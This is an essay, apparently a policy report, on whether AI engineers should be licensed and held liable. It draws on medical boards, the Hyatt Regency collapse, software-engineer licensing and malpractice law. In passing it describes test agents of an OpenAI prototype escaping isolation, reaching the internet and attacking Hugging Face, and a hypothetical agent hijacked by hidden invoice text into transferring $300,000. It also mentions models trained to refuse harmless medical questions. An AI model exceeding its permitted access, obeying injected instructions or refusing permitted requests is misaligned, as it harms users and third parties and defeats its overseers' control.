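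An AI board would probably find misconduct harder to detect than a medical board does. Injured patients can complain, and American hospitals and insurers must report certain sanctions and malpractice payments to a national data bank that medical boards can search. No such data bank covers AI engineers. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but those reports concern models and companies, and no one has to say which engineer approved what. Sharma's single federal board would at least prevent discipline from varying between states, as it does between Ohio and Indiana. But if that board were as lenient as Indiana's, there would be no stricter board to compare it with.

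### When a profession controls its own board

Members of a profession usually fill most of the seats on its licensing board, and they have an interest in keeping competitors out. Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Law and Kim retell a story from 1952 about a state governor who asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted a licence to protect the public or to raise their prices. Their spokesman replied that they were interested in "a little of each."

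The best-known legal case on the subject is about teeth whitening in North Carolina, where dentists elected by other dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board. When beauty salons and kiosks began whitening teeth for less, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, although the state's dental law did not mention whitening. Most board members had themselves earned money from whitening teeth. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking competition law.

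The board argued that it was part of the state, and that states are generally exempt from competition law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The majority held that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is exempt only when the state actively supervises it.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency, whatever its members' motives. He wrote that states had put practitioners in charge of medical and dental boards for over a century, and that the ruling would leave states unsure how many practitioners a board could have. His argument reflects a worry, shared by many defenders of professional boards, that dentists may refuse to serve if a competitor can sue them for a board's decisions. Boards would then lose people who know better than civil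 servants what counts as dangerous dentistry.

Law and Kim use historical evidence to offer a different defence of licensing. Between 1929 and 1932, doctors' incomes were no higher in states with stricter rules, as they should have been if doctors had used licensing mainly to enrich themselves. Stricter licensing was also associated with more malpractice suits, which doctors hated. Urban states adopted the laws sooner, and people there were more likely to need a doctor they did not know. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of capture, though the income data cover only four years, at the start of the Great Depression.

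Doctors led the campaign to license midwives, who competed with them, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, even though studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Licensing still saved lives. A profession's motives are therefore a poor guide to whether its rules will work, and it makes more sense to look at what the rules require.

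Sharma's plan guards against capture by giving half the board's seats to non-practitioners. The board would be federal, so the 2015 ruling on state boards would not govern it directly. But the plan also lets the board decide which tasks count as AI engineering, and the North Carolina dentists abused a very similar power when they decided that teeth whitening was dentistry. Practising engineers on the board would probably work for, and own shares in, a few large companies. They could decide that publishing a model's weights was bad practice out of real concern for safety, or because free models cut into their employers' sales, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

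Critics of licensing have suggested remedies that could also apply to AI. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, which favours replacing many licences with voluntary certificates, recommends letting governors review licensing boards' rules, as Mississippi does. It also recommends "sunset" laws, under which rules lapse unless legislators renew them. Sunset laws would suit AI better than most fields, since a rule about testing models may be obsolete within a few years.

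### How much of this applies to AI

Licensing did most for the public when many practitioners lacked basic skills and correct practice was already known. Both were true of midwives in 1910. Doctors had understood for decades how childbed fever spread, and an inspector could check whether a midwife kept clean equipment. Both were also true of appendicitis treatment, but not of cancer treatment, because no training existed that could have helped. The 150-hour rule did not meet the first condition, since CPAs already had degrees and had to pass a demanding exam.

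Engineers at frontier AI companies look more like the accountants, and their employers can judge their skill. Law and Kim think early licensing laws were looser for engineers than for doctors because firms hired most engineers and could assess their work, while patients had little way to judge a doctor's skill before choosing one. Screening would help more among small developers like those behind the faulty COVID-19 tools.

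But skilled people can still lack a particular piece of knowledge. Nobody knows how to train a model that will never misbehave, so no exam can test for that. People do know how to isolate a test, revoke an agent's credentials, keep logs that the agent cannot alter and pass a strange alarm to someone senior, and an examiner could check all of these skills. The midwives' licences suggest that a short compulsory course on what not to do and when to call for help might be worth more than an extra year of university. For people who run tests on AI agents, such a course could take days, and it would have had a reasonable chance of helping OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June.

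The evidence that licensing protects third parties is weaker, and the question is still largely open. The midwife studies measured deaths among the midwives' own patients, and Farronato and her colleagues measured customers' satisfaction. Accountants are the closest comparison to AI engineers here, because they are licensed partly to protect investors, who neither choose the auditor nor pay her directly. But Barrios measured accountants' careers rather than investors' losses, because the quality of an audit depends on too many things besides the individual auditor.

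The effect of licensing is even harder to measure when disasters are rare. Childbirth killed thousands of American women every year, so researchers could detect an 8% fall in deaths. If a licence reduced serious AI accidents by the same 8%, researchers comparing equally large groups of licensed and unlicensed companies would need roughly 2,400 accidents in the unlicensed group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Even if the licence halved the number of accidents, they would need about 50, and nobody should be willing to wait for that many.

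Regulators would have to judge the licence by near misses instead, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission but doing no damage. These are more common, and OpenAI's tests alone produced several in the two months before the Hugging Face break-in. But engineers who fear for their licences may report fewer of them, so a falling count could mean either that the licence was working or that engineers were reporting less.

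## Licensed engineers, and the attempt to license software engineers

Engineering boards can act before an accident happens. Throughout the United States, plans for structures such as buildings, bridges and dams must carry the seal of a licensed professional engineer before anyone builds from them. The seal is a stamp bearing the engineer's name, and the engineer who applies it is personally responsible for the design, however many people worked on it. Sharma would make one engineer responsible for an AI product in the same way.

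### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City opened in July 1980 with three walkways hanging above its lobby. On 17 July 1981, when at least 1,500 people were in the lobby, one walkway and the one directly below it fell, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186.

In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals describes the design error. Originally, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so that each walkway hung from the rods separately. Havens, the company making the steel parts, found this hard to build and proposed one set of rods from the ceiling to the upper walkway and a second set from the upper walkway to the lower. The upper walkway's connections then had to hold up both walkways. The original connections had 60% of the strength that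 the city's building code required, and the change cut this to 31%.

Several people could have caught the mistake. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., approved the change without the necessary calculations and assured the architect that it was sound. He told a technician who asked about it that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". Duncan had meant Havens to design the connections, but his drawings looked as though he had already done so. Hoke (2007), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers, adds that Havens passed the work to an outside firm, which made the same assumption and did no calculations either. Jack Gillum, G.C.E.'s president, had put his seal on the structural drawings without making sure that anyone had reviewed them.

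The engineers also had a second chance when the atrium roof collapsed during construction and the owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself, but the firm checked only the roof steel and then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Gillum argued that he had to rely on his staff. According to Hoke, Gillum was responsible for about ten engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, so he could have given each project less than 45 minutes in a 40-hour week. He and Duncan also argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the steel company. The court rejected both arguments. Under Missouri law at the time, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole project, unless he had disclaimed particular documents in writing. The state licensing board revoked both men's licences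 and the firm's certificate, and the court upheld the revocations in 1988, more than six years after the collapse.

The ruling matters for AI because the court held that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. Their offence was gross negligence, which the state defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and it was complete by the time their design went into the building. An AI licensing board with the same power could discipline engineers after a near miss.

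The engineers' own society was more lenient. Its conduct committee recommended expelling the engineer who had sealed the unchecked drawings, but its governing board found him not guilty of gross negligence and only suspended him for three years.

Missouri has since narrowed the rule. Under the 2005 version of the law, *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (Missouri Revised Statutes, 2005), engineers are responsible for the documents they seal and not automatically for the whole project. This is fairer to an engineer who designs only part of a building, but it makes it easier for a part to be left with nobody responsible for it, as nearly happened with the walkway connections.

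Gillum's seal did not prevent the collapse, but it made clear who was accountable. People remember the Hyatt because of the collapse, so we can't infer from this case how many bad designs other engineers catch because their names will be on them.

### Why most engineers need no licence

Havens' staff needed no licence, although the walkways depended on their work. Missouri exempts people who work full-time for a manufacturer and do engineering on its products. According to Knight and Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), nearly every state has some version of this "industrial exemption". In 2001 about 40% of American civil engineers held a licence, compared with only about 10% of electrical engineers.

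The exemption makes some sense if licences are meant to protect customers, since a manufacturer can judge its own engineers. It makes less sense if they are also meant to protect third parties, who have to rely on the manufacturer's judgement.

On 13 September 2018, gas fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, killed an 18-year-old and put 22 people in hospital. A crew working for the local gas company, Columbia Gas, had been replacing an old iron pipe with a plastic one. Regulators kept the gas pressure in people's homes low, and they measured that pressure through sensing lines attached to the old pipe. When the crew shut off the old pipe, the pressure in it dropped, so the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the homes.

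The crew had followed its instructions, which left out the step of moving the sensing lines. The federal accident report, the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), found that the engineer who drew up the plans did not yet have enough experience to take the licensing exam. Two licensed engineers signed off on the project, but neither was in "responsible charge," meaning that neither directed the engineering decisions. Massachusetts exempted utilities, so no licensed engineer had to seal the plans.

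At least one employee knew that the lines had to move and had e-mailed another department about it, yet he signed three reviews of the project without objecting. The department that maintained the regulators did not take part in any of them. OpenAI's restart of its tests in July 2026 went wrong in a similar way, because the leaders did not know what their colleagues had seen.

In November 2018 the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end its engineer-licensing exemption for utilities, and the state did so for risky gas work by the end of the year. In 2019 the NTSB asked the 34 states that still had such an exemption to remove it for gas projects. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports the agency's complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair.

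The NTSB thought that a thorough review by every department, together with an engineer's seal, would probably have caught the missing step. The evidence for the seal itself is weaker, since two licensed engineers had already signed off without noticing the omission. A legal duty to take charge of the plans might have made a difference, because one of them would then have had to ask what the old pipe was connected to.

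Better equipment might have helped more than licensing. The NTSB had investigated similar accidents since 1969, including a nearly identical one in El Paso in 1977. It also recommended safeguards that would keep working after any single mistake. Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, began installing automatic pressure controls, which work even when an engineer overlooks something.

Almost everyone who trains or tests a frontier AI model is, like Havens' staff and the gas company's engineers, an employee of the company that makes the product. The exemption in the Texas Occupations Code's *Employee of Private Corporation or Business Entity* lists computer software among the manufactured products it covers. A state that simply added AI to its existing engineering licences would mostly reach consultants and miss OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff.

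The Texas engineering board can still require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain products when necessary for public safety. But this power applies to products that the public receives or uses, so it would not clearly cover an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### Texas and the Association for Computing Machinery

Texas began licensing software engineers in June 1998. Bagert (1999) calls this inevitable in *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, because almost every state has a board that must control who uses the word "engineering", and programmers had been calling themselves software engineers since the 1970s. According to *Slowly Reaching towards Software Engineering Professionalism*, the licence let its holders present themselves to the public as engineers, offer consulting services and work on public projects.

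The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society at first agreed to help write the exam. Bagert explains that if they had stayed out, electrical engineers might have set the rules for software.

The ACM changed its position on licensing software engineers in May 1999. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a defence of the decision in the association's magazine, recounts that the Texas board told an ACM panel it wanted to license them to assure public safety. The panel concluded that no licence could do that, because nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe programs. "We do not have building codes for programs," the article explains. The ACM's leaders feared that supporting licensing would persuade the public that such knowledge existed.

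After that decision, the ACM set up a task force, chaired by Knight and Leveson, on software that could endanger lives. Its members all agreed that the existing engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective. Candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which few programmers need. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam and used only multiple-choice questions, which test facts better than judgement. Most importantly, virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt. In June 2000, after reviewing the task force's report, the ACM's council voted to leave its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society on making software engineering a profession.

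Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, answered the complaint that a licence guarantees nothing by pointing out that a college degree doesn't either, yet people still find degrees useful. He expected licensing to make the field decide what its members should know, and he warned that others would write the rules if computing experts refused to. Parnas (2002), in *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, argued that software had become critical to aircraft, medical devices and factories, so the reasons for licensing doctors and other engineers now applied to programmers too.

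Frailey had the stronger argument about guarantees. Licensing midwives saved lives without making childbirth safe, and licensing programmers could likewise have been useful without guaranteeing safety. But he had no good answer to the problem of exemptions, since even a perfect exam would have achieved little if the people writing the dangerous software did not have to take it.

Two professors at Rice University wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that, after four years, licensing in Texas had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative", and that no student had asked them about it. They had been sceptical from the start, so their impressions alone are weak evidence, but the later national exam also attracted little interest.

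### An exam with 81 candidates

*Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (Laplante, 2014) describes how the licensing exam for software engineers came about. Laplante chaired the committee that wrote it, though he had argued against licensing as late as 2005. A history of American medicine helped change his mind, because doctors had fought over licensing in much the same way. Twelve candidates took the first exam in April 2013, and six passed.

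The number of candidates for the software engineering exam never grew much. NCEES, the national council that runs engineering exams, counted 81 over the first five sittings, and only 19 people registered for April 2018. The council reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 new candidates over two sittings in a row, and it discontinued this one after April 2019.

Laplante had written that 40 states required a licence for software engineers who worked on systems that could endanger the public and who also offered their services directly to the public. He expected the requirement to cover a very small share of the profession. This narrow scope helps explain why there were only 81 candidates.

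In Canada the dispute was mostly about the title "software engineer". The national engineers' council and Newfoundland's engineering association sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty. ITBusiness.ca's *Who are you calling a software engineer?* reports that the university gave up the name, while the council continued to object to people in industry using the title without an engineering qualification it recognised. Texas was more permissive about titles, and another section of the Texas Occupations Code lets exempt employees put "engineer" on their business cards as long as they do not offer engineering services to the public.

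Restricting who can use the title "engineer" does little for safety. It may stop a customer from mistaking a programmer for a licensed engineer, but the programmer can write the same software under another title. Rice University responded to Texas's rules by renaming its software engineering course "software construction".

### Which obstacles remain for AI

Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, takes this history as a bad sign for licensing AI developers. Whether Hadley is right depends on which obstacles hindered the licensing of software engineers and whether licensing AI developers would face the same ones.

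The unsuitable exam was a problem with the existing engineering licence. A new federal board like Sharma's would have no reason to test AI engineers on thermodynamics.

The lack of agreed knowledge is still a serious problem. Nobody can calculate whether a model is safe the way Duncan could have calculated whether the walkway's connections were strong enough. But a licence could cover what engineers already know about running tests safely, long before anyone writes the equivalent of a building code for models.

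The lack of a legal requirement probably hurt software licensing most, and the same problem applies fully to AI, since no American law yet requires a licensed person to approve an AI model. By 2013 software engineers had a licensing exam written by experts in their field, but hardly anyone took it because hardly anyone needed to pass it to do their job. The figures for other engineers fit this explanation. Civil engineers, who regularly submit plans to public agencies that require an engineer's seal, were four times as likely as electrical engineers to hold a licence. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, calls such a requirement "demand-side legislation" and lists it among the things every traditional profession has. He expects efforts to turn software development into an engineering discipline to fail without it.

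Software also crosses borders easily. Knight and Leveson objected that a large project might need engineers with licences in every state where the company had offices or customers. A federal licence would solve this within the United States, but it would not bind developers abroad. Licensing is easier to apply to frontier AI than it was to software in one respect. Software engineers were writing programs at thousands of companies, while only a few companies train the leading AI models, so a regulator could find the person approving each release.

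This history gives strong reasons to doubt a voluntary AI licence, or one that exempts employees. It is weaker evidence about requiring a licensed engineer's seal on a few dangerous decisions, because nobody tried that for software. Only the engineers who authorise those decisions would need a licence, just as only the person who authorises the plans needs one on a building project.

That could leave very few people to license. If five companies each had ten qualified signers, a national exam would have 50 candidates in its first year and perhaps a few each year after that. With so few candidates, an AI board would probably do better to interview them and examine their past work than to maintain a multiple-choice test.

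### What a seal on an AI model would involve

A signer could certify that the company had run certain tests on this version of the model, that the results were accurate, that the listed safeguards worked and that staff had investigated every known case of forbidden behaviour. Nobody could honestly certify that the model would never misbehave. Missouri lets engineers state beside the seal which documents they answer for, and an AI signer could use a similar statement to exclude training data she had never seen. The law would then have to make sure that someone else sealed whatever she left out, or there could be work that nobody answered for, as there was between Duncan and Havens.

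It would make more sense to require an engineer's seal for each decision that could let a dangerous model reach the outside world, not just for releases. A requirement limited to releases would not have covered OpenAI's prototype.

| Decision | What the signer would need to know | What the signer would need the power to do |
|---|---|---|
| Start a test with safeguards off | What the agents can reach, and whether the isolation works | Delay the test or cut off the agents' access |
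| Restart a test after an alarm | What caused the alarm, and what every team has seen the agents do | Keep the test stopped until someone has explained the alarm |
| Release a model | How this version performed in testing, and how it is known to fail | Refuse the release or limit who can use the model |
| Change a released model | How it differs from the version with the seal | Withdraw the model or restore the earlier version |

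The last row is there because of the Hyatt collapse. After Gillum had sealed the drawings, a change that Duncan thought was minor made the design much more dangerous. Giving a model a new tool or relaxing one of its safeguards could look just as minor. A signer cannot approve every small update, but she may not have to. NiSource requires a seal only for gas projects on a list of riskier types, such as those that change the pressure in the system. An AI company could draw up a similar list, with any new access to the internet near the top. If anyone can download a model's weights, the power to withdraw it would be worthless, so the signer would have to be surer before its release.

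Signers would also need enough time to check the work. Gillum was responsible for 60 or 70 projects at once and could not have checked them all. A board could limit how many models and tests one person may seal, and require that person to direct the safety work instead of only reviewing it at the end. Missouri made it a crime for engineers to seal plans that neither they nor people under their immediate supervision had prepared. Without such a rule, a company could pay someone to seal any model it wanted to release.

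Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, proposes a looser arrangement in which every software project has one clear owner, usually the lead engineer, who can veto decisions that affect safety. He would support this with a voluntary accreditation, perhaps run by the ACM. The exam drew only 81 candidates, which suggests that accreditation may also attract few engineers. A company could introduce the veto without waiting for a law, but it could also overrule the engineer. If the law instead forbade a release without a seal, the company would need the signer's agreement.

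A compulsory seal would also make refusal more effective, because few people could take the signer's place. But the company would choose its signers and might pick people who seldom refuse. A licensing board could make this harder by requiring signers to record their reasons for any refusal, and by showing those reasons to anyone the company asks next.

The opposite danger is that signers refuse too often. A signer could lose her career over an accident, but she might gain little from a model that helps millions of people. A published list of required checks would reduce her fear of being punished. Duncan and Gillum lost their licences for conscious indifference to their duty, and a signer who had carried out every check would have good evidence against the same charge.

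## Malpractice liability and the professional standard of care

People hurt in an accident usually have to sue for compensation, because revoking an engineer's licence pays them nothing. The most general claim they can bring is negligence, which already applies to AI companies whether or not their engineers have licences. If courts began to treat AI developers as professionals, the claim would be for malpractice, and the courts would judge carelessness by a different standard.

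### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a company releases an AI agent that pays bills. Its developers have tested how accurately the agent reads invoices, but not whether hidden text on an invoice can take control of it. A property manager uses the agent to handle her tenants' deposits. A fraudster sends her an invoice with hidden instructions, the agent transfers $300,000 to him, and the tenants sue the AI company.

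*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Bryan Choi, 2024) explains that plaintiffs suing an AI company for negligence must first prove that it owed them a duty of care. This is usually easy, because courts recognise a general duty not to put others at unreasonable risk, though a court might decide that the company could not have foreseen harm to, for example, a customer's tenants.

The tenants must then show a breach, meaning the company took less care than a reasonable developer would have. A jury normally decides this, and it expects hobbyists who build models to have the same basic knowledge as paid experts.

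To prove causation, the tenants need to show that the missing test would probably have prevented the theft and that the theft was a foreseeable result of skipping it. The company would blame the fraudster, but courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger.

Finally, the damage must be of a kind the law recognises. Injuries and property damage qualify, but courts often reject claims for purely financial losses, so the tenants could lose even if the rest of their case is strong. If the company had caught the transfer in time, they would have no claim, because negligence requires actual damage. Missouri's licensing board, by contrast, could have disciplined the Hyatt engineers before the walkways fell.

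### How professional status would change the case

Courts judge doctors and lawyers by customary care, which is what competent practitioners actually do. According to *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), the jury may ask only whether the defendant departed from the field's customs, not whether those customs are sensible. Expert witnesses normally have to establish what the customs are. In many states, courts won't hear a malpractice claim until a member of the profession has certified in writing that it has merit. Where practitioners disagree, a defendant who followed a recognised minority view has taken enough care.

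| | Ordinary negligence | Professional malpractice |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury asks about the missing test | Would a reasonable developer have run it? | Do developers customarily run it? |
| Half of developers skip the test | The company could still lose | The company would probably win |
| Nearly all developers run it | Strong evidence of carelessness | The company would probably lose |
| Expert witnesses | Often useful | Usually essential |
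| Purely financial loss | Courts often reject the claim | Victims can sometimes recover it |
| A contract that excludes liability | Sometimes protects the company | Does not protect it |

The professional standard would make it harder for the tenants to prove that the bill-paying company was careless, but could make it easier for them to recover the money they lost. Choi calls it a mistake to think of the professional standard as simply a higher one.

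Sharma values malpractice law partly because it lets some third parties sue, which she thinks would make engineers consider people beyond their employer and its customers. Courts once feared that this would allow too many claims, and they still limit who can sue. Many states let outsiders sue an accountant only if the accountant knew that they, or a small group like them, would rely on the work. The tenants might not meet a requirement like that, and Hugging Face would be even less likely to, because it did not rely on OpenAI's test at all.

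### Custom as a shield

After an accident, a jury can easily conclude that one more test would have prevented it. Sharma argues that a standard of customary care protects diligent engineers from this hindsight, because the jury has to defer to experts. The standard would give engineers another reason to refuse orders to skip a customary test, because skipping it would be malpractice. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a reason not to issue such orders.

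A standard of care based on custom promotes safety only where the custom is already careful. If most developers don't test for hidden instructions, the standard protects them from liability, and an engineer who wants to run the test can't cite custom to justify it.

Choi's article treats disagreement among experts as a reason for customary care. When experts can't agree on one reasonable way to work, a court can at least punish conduct that every school of thought rejects. If AI developers came to agree on good practice, he thinks courts could go back to asking what was reasonable, as they have with architects and engineers. This contradicts Sharma's description of Choi as sceptical of a professional standard for AI engineers because the field is young and lacks agreed standards.

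In *AI Malpractice*, Choi argued that courts should defer to an occupation's customs only if its work depends on judgement, sometimes goes badly even in competent hands, and provides an essential service. AI development clearly met the second condition in 2024 and largely met the first, since developers chose many training settings by trial and error. He doubted that it met the third. He compared AI to early aviation, which was promising but not yet essential, and the law made operators pay for crashes even if they had been careful. Choi favoured the same rule, called strict liability, for AI in the short term. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, later that year, he gave more weight to negligence and wrote that customary care was arguably a better fit for AI than a single standard of reasonableness.

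Many more people depend on AI now than in 2024, so his doubt is less convincing for widely used products. It is still strong for something like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because no customer relied on it.

Choi argues that licences and ethics codes are neither necessary nor sufficient for courts to apply customary care, but courts would still need evidence of what is customary. In a malpractice trial over OpenAI's decision of 27 June, an expert would have to say what staff at other companies do when agents under test set off a security alarm. Few people outside the leading companies would know. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to those companies, which could make their testimony less reliable. If the other companies would also have let the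 test continue, the expert's testimony would help OpenAI.

### The tugboats without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight, in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day and each tug lost a barge, though the crews survived. Radio forecasts had warned of the wind, and several other tows had taken shelter. The two tugs missed the evening forecast because the only radios on board belonged to the crews and were not working.

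In *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the tugs' owner should have supplied working radios, although only one company on the coast did so. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, an edited text for economics students, includes the passage that made the case famous, in which Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He held the tugs liable, but he could have reached the same result on narrower grounds, because he also found that the trade had no general custom about radios.

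Hand noted that a good radio cost little and offered great protection. In 1947 he turned this reasoning into a formula, under which a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm. Suppose the missing test of the bill-paying agent would have cost $20,000 and prevented a 10% chance of a $300,000 theft. The expected loss is $30,000, so skipping the test was negligent, even if every competitor skipped it too.

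Courts have mostly not applied this rule to doctors. A well-known exception came in 1974, when the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for failing to test a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40, but the test was cheap and harmless. Choi cites scholars who think courts are gradually moving from custom to reasonableness for doctors in general.

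For AI, Hand's approach makes most sense for cheap precautions that clearly work, such as checking that agents in a hacking test cannot reach the internet. Jurors can understand such precautions without deferring to the industry. They would struggle much more to decide which training method makes a model less deceptive. In disputes like that, a customary care standard would spare engineers from guessing what a jury will think. Choi allows for some of this difference, since even under customary care, courts can punish obviously unacceptable practices without hearing expert evidence. He suggests compiling a list of the worst AI practices, as cybersecurity bodies have begun to do in their field.

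### Whether lawsuits make doctors safer

Anaesthesia is an encouraging example. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards that required a qualified person to stay with the patient throughout an operation and to check breathing and circulation continually. High malpractice premiums gave anaesthetists a financial reason to prevent injuries as well as a medical one. Serious injuries and premiums both fell over the following years. But hospitals were also buying better equipment, such as monitors that measure oxygen in the blood, so it's hard to tell how much the standards contributed, and even harder to tell how much the fear of lawsuits did.

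*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020) reports that Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and found that greater exposure to liability was not associated with better care. The studies used measures of exposure including the number of claims, the price of insurance and changes in state law.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) studied states that capped the damages patients could win for pain and suffering. If the threat of damages made doctors more careful, care should have got worse after a cap. It barely changed on any of their measures, which included deaths in hospital, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Having no cap plausibly reduced hospital deaths from selected conditions by 2% at most.

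They then looked at states that had replaced local custom with a national standard for judging doctors. Care improved substantially where the new standard demanded better care than local doctors had been giving, and it did not get worse where the standard demanded less.

Suppose doctors in one state screen 60% of eligible patients for a disease. If courts judge doctors by local custom, a doctor who also screens 60% has little to fear from a lawsuit, whether damages are capped or unlimited. If courts start to expect 80%, she has a reason to screen more. Frakes and Jena conclude that malpractice law has had little effect because it mostly holds doctors to what they already do. In the published version (Frakes and Jena 2016), they present the finding more cautiously, as evidence that quality may improve under higher standards.

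Some studies find that patients suffer more harm when malpractice damages are capped. Frakes and Jena cite research finding that caps led to more preventable complications in childbirth, and a Texas study finding that harm to hospital patients rose after the state capped damages in 2003. They treat the Texas result with caution because it covers only one state.

This evidence is a problem for Sharma's plan, because a customary standard would require AI engineers to do only what other AI engineers do. Her board could avoid the problem by writing standards stricter than current practice, if courts then applied them. Larger damages awards alone might achieve much less.

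### Caution that protects only the defendant

Fear of lawsuits can also lead to defensive medicine, care that protects the doctor from a claim without helping the patient. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) measured it by studying American military patients. Active-duty service members treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice, but their families could, and so could service members who went to civilian hospitals.

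Frakes and Gruber compared service members treated on base, where they could not sue, with those treated off base, where they could. Their data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013 (NBER, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, 2018). They used family members to allow for other differences between the two settings, and also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members to off-base care. Hospital patients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital.

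Military doctors are more often salaried than other doctors, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. Liability also does not always lead to more treatment. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, which uses the same military rules to study childbirth, found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits increased caesareans.

An AI company practising defensively might add warnings that nobody reads or train its model to refuse harmless medical questions. Worse, van der Merwe and colleagues warn that it might avoid investigating or recording dangers, because claimants could use its records against it. A detailed public account, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, helps other companies avoid the same mistakes but also gives claimants' lawyers material for a case.

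Some of the extra testing that lawsuits prompt could still be worthwhile in AI. American hospitals already test patients a lot, so testing somewhat less may do little harm. The first test of whether strangers can hijack an agent that controls people's money is probably worth much more than another scan of a healthy 25-year-old.

### When the harm is too large to pay for

A company can't pay more than it has. The table assumes a 0.1% chance of an accident, an engineer with $3 million and a company with $50 billion, and it ignores insurance.

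| Size of the accident | Expected harm | Engineer's expected loss, at most | Company's expected loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $3,000 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $3,000 | $50 million |

For the trillion-dollar accident, a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $1 billion to society, but a company that cared only about its own money would spend no more than $50 million on it. The engineer's personal liability adds almost nothing to that incentive. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit damages for very large harms because they consider the full amount unfair.

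In practice the engineer would rarely pay even $3,000, because the company or its insurer would normally pay the victims. Employers share liability for what their staff do at work, and California law generally requires them to cover employees' losses from doing their jobs. A malpractice judgment could still damage her reputation or put her licence at risk.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the incentive to be careful. A company gains little by adding a safeguard if its premium stays the same. If the insurer inspects the company's tests and charges less when they are well isolated, the company saves money immediately. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums might influence companies more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit, but only if insurers can judge the risk. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. Choi wrote in 2024 that malpractice insurance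 for individual AI developers did not yet exist.

Causation is another obstacle. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. If another company had altered the model first, that company and the original developer could blame each other. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI matched the attack to its own agents. If OpenAI had kept poorer logs or been less willing to admit fault, Hugging Face might have had nobody to sue.

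Lawsuits also deter only companies that see the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that most underestimate the risk. Courts often take years to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before then, leaving no ruling to guide the next company.

### The law in late 2026

In the United States, Congress has passed no general liability law for AI developers, so claims against them still rest mainly on state negligence and product liability law. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. They thought a company could plausibly be liable under existing law if researchers asked a model to write a computer worm and the worm escaped from the test. The Hugging Face incident two years later was fairly similar to this scenario.

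Product liability lets a victim focus on a defect in the product instead of its makers' conduct. Courts had usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design but did not decide whether the company was liable.

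Companies' own safety commitments may also count against them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because American courts can use them to judge what care was reasonable. Courts often treat breaking a safety law as stronger evidence of negligence than breaking a voluntary standard. Since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, a victim could argue that breaching the framework was itself negligent.

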